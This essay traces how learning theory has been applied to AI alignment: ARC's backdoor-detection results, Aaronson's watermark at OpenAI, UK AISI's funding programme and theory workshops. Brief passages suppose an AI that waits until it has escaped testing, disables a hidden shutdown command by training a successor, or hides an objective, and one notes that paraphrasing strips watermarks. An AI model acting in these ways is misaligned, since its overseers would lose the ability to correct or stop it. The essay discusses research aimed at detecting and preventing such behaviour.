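When computing power is limited, any class that a learner can efficiently PAC-learn is also efficiently defensible. Suppose a saboteur has altered how the clean-up program treats one file in ten million. The defender draws 7,400 random files, labels them with the suspect program itself, and learns a new rule from the labels. The chance that the sample contains an altered file is below 0.1 per cent, so the new rule is almost certainly a good copy of the clean program. The defender then raises an alarm whenever the suspect program and the new rule disagree. This catches about 98 per cent of triggers,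 with false alarms on at most about 2 per cent of other files. The reverse doesn't hold, since ARC found that small decision trees are easier to defend than to learn.

The defence depends on the trigger being random. If the saboteur could choose a type of file that never appears in the defender's sample, relearning the rule would give no protection. Nor would it protect against an AI that waits for evidence that it has left the testers' control. Results in cryptography also imply, under widely accepted assumptions, that no efficient method can find every behaviour hidden in a sufficiently complex program.

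This is a clear success on the first test, because alignment researchers used PAC learnability and VC dimension to state exactly when a defence exists. Developers can't yet apply that condition to large neural networks, which are too expressive for the known guarantees.

ARC's current programme moves further from PAC learning, which relies on samples. According to an overview by one of its researchers, ARC wants "mechanistic" estimates, made without assuming that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a million, testers need about three million random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. ARC hopes to calculate this probability from the model's weights instead, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

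The overview illustrates the difference with whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1, the usual estimate is the sample's average, 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that the scores behave like independent coin tosses with an average of zero. The checked scores then provide no information about the other billion numbers, so the estimate is only their total, 40, divided by 2^30, or about 0.00000004. The estimate may be poor if the presumption is wrong, but ARC expects that some underlying structure would explain the failure and could be used to improve the estimate.

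The central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for every type of network there is a mechanistic method at least as accurate as sampling for the same computational effort, on average over networks with random weights. ARC has a method that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, when the weights and inputs are random. Real models have trained weights, so ARC plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms. It hopes this will avoid the cryptographic limits, which apply to someone who sees only the finished program.

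Large parts of the plan are missing. ARC has spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people put to a chatbot, or on what a model should be aligned to. The researcher also can't describe how to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, which the group has long wanted to do. In its work on structure, ARC doesn't yet have a single non-trivial example that it fully understands, and the overview says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

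## 2022 to 2026: funders, workshops and laboratories try to join the two

Christiano, Kosoy and Skalse came to alignment because they were already worried about the problem. From 2022, organisations began recruiting theorists who had built their careers on other subjects. OpenAI took on a complexity theorist, the British government set up an international research fund, and three theory conferences announced workshops on AI. These organisations had little trouble attracting interest but more difficulty finding questions that a theorist could answer.

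### Aaronson's brief at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about randomness in 2008, did not take up alignment research for another 14 years. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), he explained that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data to make progress, because researchers need some external way to find out when they are wrong. He thought alignment had lacked both for decades, whereas quantum computing, his own field, had a theory long before it had interesting machines, and deep learning had data without a theory.

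Aaronson changed his mind once there were language models to experiment on. Readers of his blog had asked what would persuade him to work on alignment, and he had replied that he would need a technical question with some chance of an answer. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, saw the exchange and recruited him. In a June 2022 post, *OpenAI!*, Aaronson described his job as working out what computational complexity could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want. He took a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin, which was later extended to two years.

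The safety researchers he met were keener on complexity theory than he was. They wanted to know whether theorems like IP = PSPACE, the forerunner of the debate theorem, could help people check a powerful AI. But such a theorem needs an exact statement, and nobody has managed to turn "this AI will be nice" into one.

One of his first ideas was closer to learning theory. He wanted to know how many examples a learner needs if a wrong query might kill it. He later called this "Minesweeper learning", after the computer game in which each safe square gives information about its neighbours and hitting a mine ends the game. Playing Minesweeper optimally is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

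Kosoy, whose delegating agents were designed for such environments, replied under the post with a related result. If the environment has no traps, an agent can approach the best possible long-run performance in polynomial time. With traps, approximating that performance is NP-hard, even if the agent's running time is allowed to grow with the combined size of the tables that describe every environment it considers possible. The exchange between the two fields was useful, but Aaronson did not include learning in dangerous environments among the problems he listed in a talk three years later.

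### How the watermark works

By November 2022, Aaronson was looking for projects that OpenAI could run on its current models, that addressed a real safety worry, and that theoretical computer science could help with. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he admitted that he had feared there would be none. His main project was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that lets a company recognise text from its own model.

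A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software around it then picks a word at random. (Strictly, it picks a token, which may be part of a word.) Aaronson replaced the random pick with one that only looks random. A secret key and the last few words together determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. In the usual form of the method, known as Gumbel-max sampling, the software picks the word with the highest value of

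r^(1/p),

where p is the word's probability. Suppose the model gives "warm" a probability of 0.7 and "cold" 0.3, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Their scores are 0.37 and 0.70, so the next word is "cold".

To anyone without the key, each word still turns up exactly as often as the model intended. The chance that a word's score is below m is m^p. The chance that all the other scores are below m is m^(1−p), because the other probabilities add up to 1 − p. The word therefore wins with probability

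∫₀¹ p·m^(p−1) · m^(1−p) dm = p.

Anyone with the key can recompute r for every word in a document. In text from any other source, r averages 0.5. When the model was choosing between two equally likely words, it picked the one with the larger r, and the larger of two random numbers averages 0.67. An average that high over 100 such choices would occur by chance less than once in a million documents. Where only one word makes sense, as in a list of prime numbers, the model has no choice to make, so the text can't carry a signal.

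Aaronson proved an upper limit on the number of words a detector needs, which depends on how much the model's choice of word can vary at each step. He could prove this because the method works outside the neural network and assumes nothing about what the network has learnt. A colleague at OpenAI built a prototype, which usually needed only a few hundred tokens. Changing a few words leaves most of the signal in place, but having another AI paraphrase the text removes it, as does asking for an essay in French and machine-translating the answer.

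This is a success for theory, but the theory comes from cryptography and statistics. A watermark helps detect people who conceal their use of AI, and it gives no information about whether a model will do what its developers intend. Aaronson has argued that it raises the deeper question of whether one can mark an AI so that its ideas remain recognisable however somebody rewords them.

### What became of the watermark

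OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's method. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (August 2024) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the tool had been ready for about a year. Nearly a third of ChatGPT users had told OpenAI that a detector would put them off, although people in a separate worldwide survey supported detection by four to one. Google DeepMind did put a very similar method into its Gemini models.

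OpenAI introduced a text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 because the EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine, as OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) explains. It starts with users in the European Union. In August, Anthropic had announced a watermark based on Google's for the same reason, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

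The statistician Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain paper, explained how its watermark works in an interview with a Chinese newspaper (樊 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). In some earlier schemes, the key and the preceding words fix the next word completely, so a user who repeats a question may keep getting the same answer. TextGrain only shifts the probabilities. If two words are equally likely, half the possible keys might raise the first word's chance to 70 per cent and the other half lower it to 30. The designers limited how much the watermark may reduce the model's freedom to choose words.

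At a target false-alarm rate of one per cent, the detector recognises about 80 per cent of 200-token passages and 95 per cent of 400-token passages on a subject like psychology. Editing is still a serious weakness. Rijo (2026) reports that detection of OpenAI's text watermark drops to 17 per cent after 25 per cent of the words change.

Other developers have adopted Gumbel-max sampling itself. Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz (2026), in *Watermarking in vLLM*, added it to a widely used open-source program for running language models. In December 2026, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* combined it with several hidden sets of keys, so that repeated questions get varied answers. Mistral backs the system with machine-checked proofs and reports that it detects 91 to 95 per cent of marked texts, with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. The theory was available four years earlier, so regulation rather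 than a better theorem brought watermarks into most of the big companies' products.

### The shortage of formal problems

Laboratory support for outside theorists had depended heavily on Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited Aaronson and led his team. Both resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and the company split the team up. Aaronson's leave was due to end that summer anyway.

Sutskever's requests illustrate the main intellectual obstacle. In their weekly calls he encouraged Aaronson's projects, but said he really wanted a mathematical definition of goodness. Aaronson told a reader, in a comment under *Openness on OpenAI*, his post about the resignations, that problems of the form "formalize X" are "a dime a dozen". He said it is much rarer for somebody to have already formalised X and to have a conjecture for others to prove or disprove.

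Aaronson's proposal for a secret off switch shows the difference. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues argued that, for certain simple models, a trainer can plant a hidden command that nobody else can find in any reasonable time, under standard assumptions in cryptography. Aaronson suggested planting a command that shuts the AI down. "Undetectable" has an exact definition, so theorists can check the argument, and some have since found technical problems with it. But an AI might disable a command without finding it, for example by training a successor that lacks it. A useful switch would also have to be unremovable, or removable only with drawbacks the AI would not accept, and nobody has yet defined that.

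Some questions from alignment have the right form. Christiano asked one about networks that take 2n bits as input and give n numbers as output. Suppose n is 20 and the network's weights are random. The chance that all 20 outputs are negative for a particular input is about one in a million, but there are about a trillion inputs, so roughly a million of them should give all-negative outputs. If a network has no such input, that looks like a striking coincidence. Christiano conjectured that a short piece of evidence always exists that would distinguish such a network from a random one. The all-negative output stands for a catastrophe, so the evidence would support a claim that the catastrophe cannot happen.

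Before researchers could work on this question, they had to know when the calculation above applies. In many random networks it does not, because signals become so uniform on the way through that nearly every input gives the same output. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar worked out the condition for networks much wider than they are deep. The function that each artificial neuron computes must average zero on random input. ReLU, the most common choice, meets this condition only if one subtracts a suitable constant. Aaronson and Dunbar did not settle the conjecture, and Aaronson doubts that it is true.

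In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk to a UK AISI workshop in October 2025, Aaronson called recent progress in alignment "almost entirely empirical". After several years he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do, only a collection of promising cases. Among other things, he hoped for theorems that explain why models often succeed on unfamiliar kinds of data, as PAC learning and VC dimension explained success on familiar kinds. He now runs a group in Austin on a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and has invited alignment researchers to bring it their problems.

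### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute tried to collect such problems on a larger scale. On 30 July 2025 it launched The Alignment Project with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced grants for researchers of up to £1 million, a share of up to £5 million in computing credits, and a chance of private investment. This was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment work the year before. The institute told alignment researchers that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought their community underrated.

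Theorists are well represented among the seven advisers. They include Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, and Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the 2019 argument against uniform convergence. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, wrote in a statement published by UK AISI that provable guarantees suit cases where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". Goldwasser supported such guarantees because AI systems are attractive targets for attack. Aaronson reasoned similarly in 2008 when he defended worst-case analysis as a way to prepare for inputs nobody can predict.

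More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI asked 101 applicants for full proposals and announced 60 grants in February 2026, about one for every 13 applications. By then Microsoft had joined and total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

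UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists learning theory among the fields it supports. It describes three of the projects, including a plan by Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero for an AI that proposes and checks hypotheses without pursuing goals, and a project led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris that applies the economics of incentives and information to AI systems.

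The project closest to learning theory comes from Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. Standard training methods make it hard to predict which of many good solutions a network will end up with. Their alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, is designed to reach solutions with known probabilities. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones. It could also narrow the gap between real training and theories such as singular learning theory, which describe an idealised learner. The grant pays for larger-scale tests, including whether the predictability gives any practical control. Ten months is too short to judge the grants by their results.

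UK AISI originally promised a second round of funding for summer 2026. By August, it said on its page for *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. A single round of funding gives theorists much less reason to change subject than a regular programme would.

### Which questions a theorist could answer

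UK AISI published a long list of questions in learning theory alongside the fund. The questions vary widely in how much a theorist would have to define before starting work.

One of the most precise questions is about hidden rewards. The true reward R* depends on a state of the world, S, that the AI never sees directly. The AI sees only observations and chooses actions, and people occasionally label the results. The question is when these data determine R* and how many labels the AI needs.

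Part of the answer is easy to prove. Suppose an AI manages a clinic's appointments, and both it and the people who label its work see only the records. Patients who got well and patients who stopped coming are both recorded as "recovered". A reward for real recoveries and a reward for recorded ones then fit every possible label equally well, so no amount of data can separate them. The harder part is to find upper and lower limits on R* that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions even when R* cannot be learned.

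Without further assumptions, nobody can satisfy the request for an algorithm with low regret despite traps and a false hypothesis class, as the example of the two doors showed. The request also looks precise, but it leaves the theorist to choose those assumptions, perhaps an adviser or a limit on how traps can be hidden, and the value of the theorem will depend on that choice.

UK AISI also wants a prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets an agent calculate the best plan in polynomial time. This is difficult because planning around traps is NP-hard in general, as Kosoy pointed out in the comment to Aaronson. The prior would have to exclude the hard cases but still include the real world.

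Other questions are partly mathematical. One concerns the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some rule in the class is always right. It is at most 100 for the clean-up program. UK AISI asks whether a newer version, for learners that may give several possible answers, can be extended to deep networks and used to predict how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

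The ordinary dimension is infinite even for rules of the form "say yes above some cut-off", because the adversary can always place the next case in the middle of the range where the cut-off might still lie. Networks with continuous inputs can represent such rules, so a theorist would first need a definition that gives finite values for them. Researchers would then have to test by experiment whether the result predicts resistance to jailbreaks.

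One of UK AISI's least precise proposals is for a "deceptive-goal indicator", a measurable statistic that correlates with any objective a model is actively hiding. There is no agreed test for whether a network has an objective at all. Researchers could train models to hide an objective and look for a statistic that identifies them, but it might fail on a model that developed its objective on its own. UK AISI also asks for a map of the conditions under which training leads to harmless or deceptive models, but doesn't say which quantities the map should show. Another question for theorists is how to limit the harm an attacker can cause, on a scale from a typing error in a hospital note to a hundredfold overdose. Answering it would require a measure of harm.

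These loose questions may well be the most important on the list. Aaronson found many of this kind, and a theorist who takes one on might spend a year on definitions without having a theorem to publish.

### Workshops at three conferences

The organisers of *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI*, a workshop at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) in June 2026, said that progress in generative AI "has largely proceeded without engaging with the theoretical foundations" of their field. They also argued that cryptography, social choice, learning theory and statistics were already providing practical tools. Their main questions were how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, how to recognise AI-generated content, how to respect people's differing preferences, and how to make systems safe and interpretable. Watermarks fit this programme well, but the question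 of how a model will act once it has more power than in any test is less prominent.

This was one of eight workshops at the event. STOC's *Workshops* also lists one on understanding language models through theoretical computer science and a full day on whether AI can do theory.

COLT's workshop on 29 June was about learning among AI agents. The announcement that Dughmi (2026) circulated, *Learning in an Agentic World*, named AI safety as one of six fields the organisers hoped to bring together. They asked for short abstracts on subjects such as the reliability of language models and learning when others respond strategically. One organiser was Avrim Blum, whose survey of online learning had supplied the proofs that Yudkowsky criticised in 2008.

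A workshop planned for 6 July at the Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) was directly about alignment. Its organisers treated misalignment as an incentive problem, like that of an employer who cannot observe how hard an employee works, and invited papers on subjects including contracts, monitoring and debate. They also accepted work that had appeared elsewhere and published no proceedings.

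These terms made it easy for theorists to take part, since they could present existing research and still publish it in their usual venues. Attendance is therefore weak evidence that anyone has changed what they work on. Better evidence would be papers at COLT or STOC in 2027 that answer a question first raised by an alignment researcher.

### When AI systems write the proofs

Proofs have become much easier to produce. In September 2025, Aaronson described how GPT-5 had helped him prove a result about quantum complexity after several wrong attempts (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought it could help a researcher who was stuck, but almost certainly couldn't write a whole correct paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the central conjectures in Aaronson's field, and Anthropic posted a refutation by its own model.

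The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions that each involve at most three of the variables. It held that the number of steps any method needs grows like 2^(cn) for some positive c. Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that its model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

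Many proofs that a problem is hard assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support, but the damage to the results in this history is limited. Bounds on regret or on the number of examples concern information rather than computing steps, so they still hold. The theorems about debate do not rely on the hypothesis. Kosoy's hardness result for agents in environments with traps also survives, because P versus NP is still open. However, theorists can no longer use the hypothesis to estimate how much time such an agent would need.

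Making proofs easier to write and check could help alignment theory more than most subjects, because it has so few people to do either. In 2016 one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers found gaps in MIRI's proof about delayed feedback, and the first version of the 2025 debate theorem was false. A proof checker would have exposed both problems before publication, without requiring a willing specialist. But it can only confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that real arguments are stable enough for the debate theorem to apply.

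Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't remove the shortage Aaronson described. An AI that can settle a conjecture in a day is most useful to people who already have conjectures. AI systems may soon be good at turning vague worries into definitions too, but somebody would still have to judge whether a definition captures the worry, which a proof checker can't do. For now, AI has probably helped most with the precise questions on UK AISI's list.

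### Eighteen-month horizons

Fast progress also gives laboratories a reason to avoid slow research. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks. On 3 December 2026, it announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it would shift its focus from explaining networks fully to safety work that can bring benefits within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was finding it more manageable to translate the model's internal activity into text. Such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

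The decision concerned interpretability rather than learning theory, but similar reasoning would count against most of the theory in this history. A manager who expects much more capable models within two years will usually prefer an imperfect monitor to a theorem about an idealised agent. The first prover-estimator debate protocol appeared about five years after Barnes and Christiano described the problem it addresses, and Kosoy's programme has run since 2018 without producing a practical algorithm.

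The two pressures partly offset each other. If a proof takes days, a theorist can do a good deal of mathematics in eighteen months, so a short horizon need not exclude someone who arrives with a well-posed question. It is much harder on someone who expects to spend the first year finding one. Universities can still allow that year. The fellowships Aaronson advertised for his group in Austin, for example, start in autumn 2026 and last two years.
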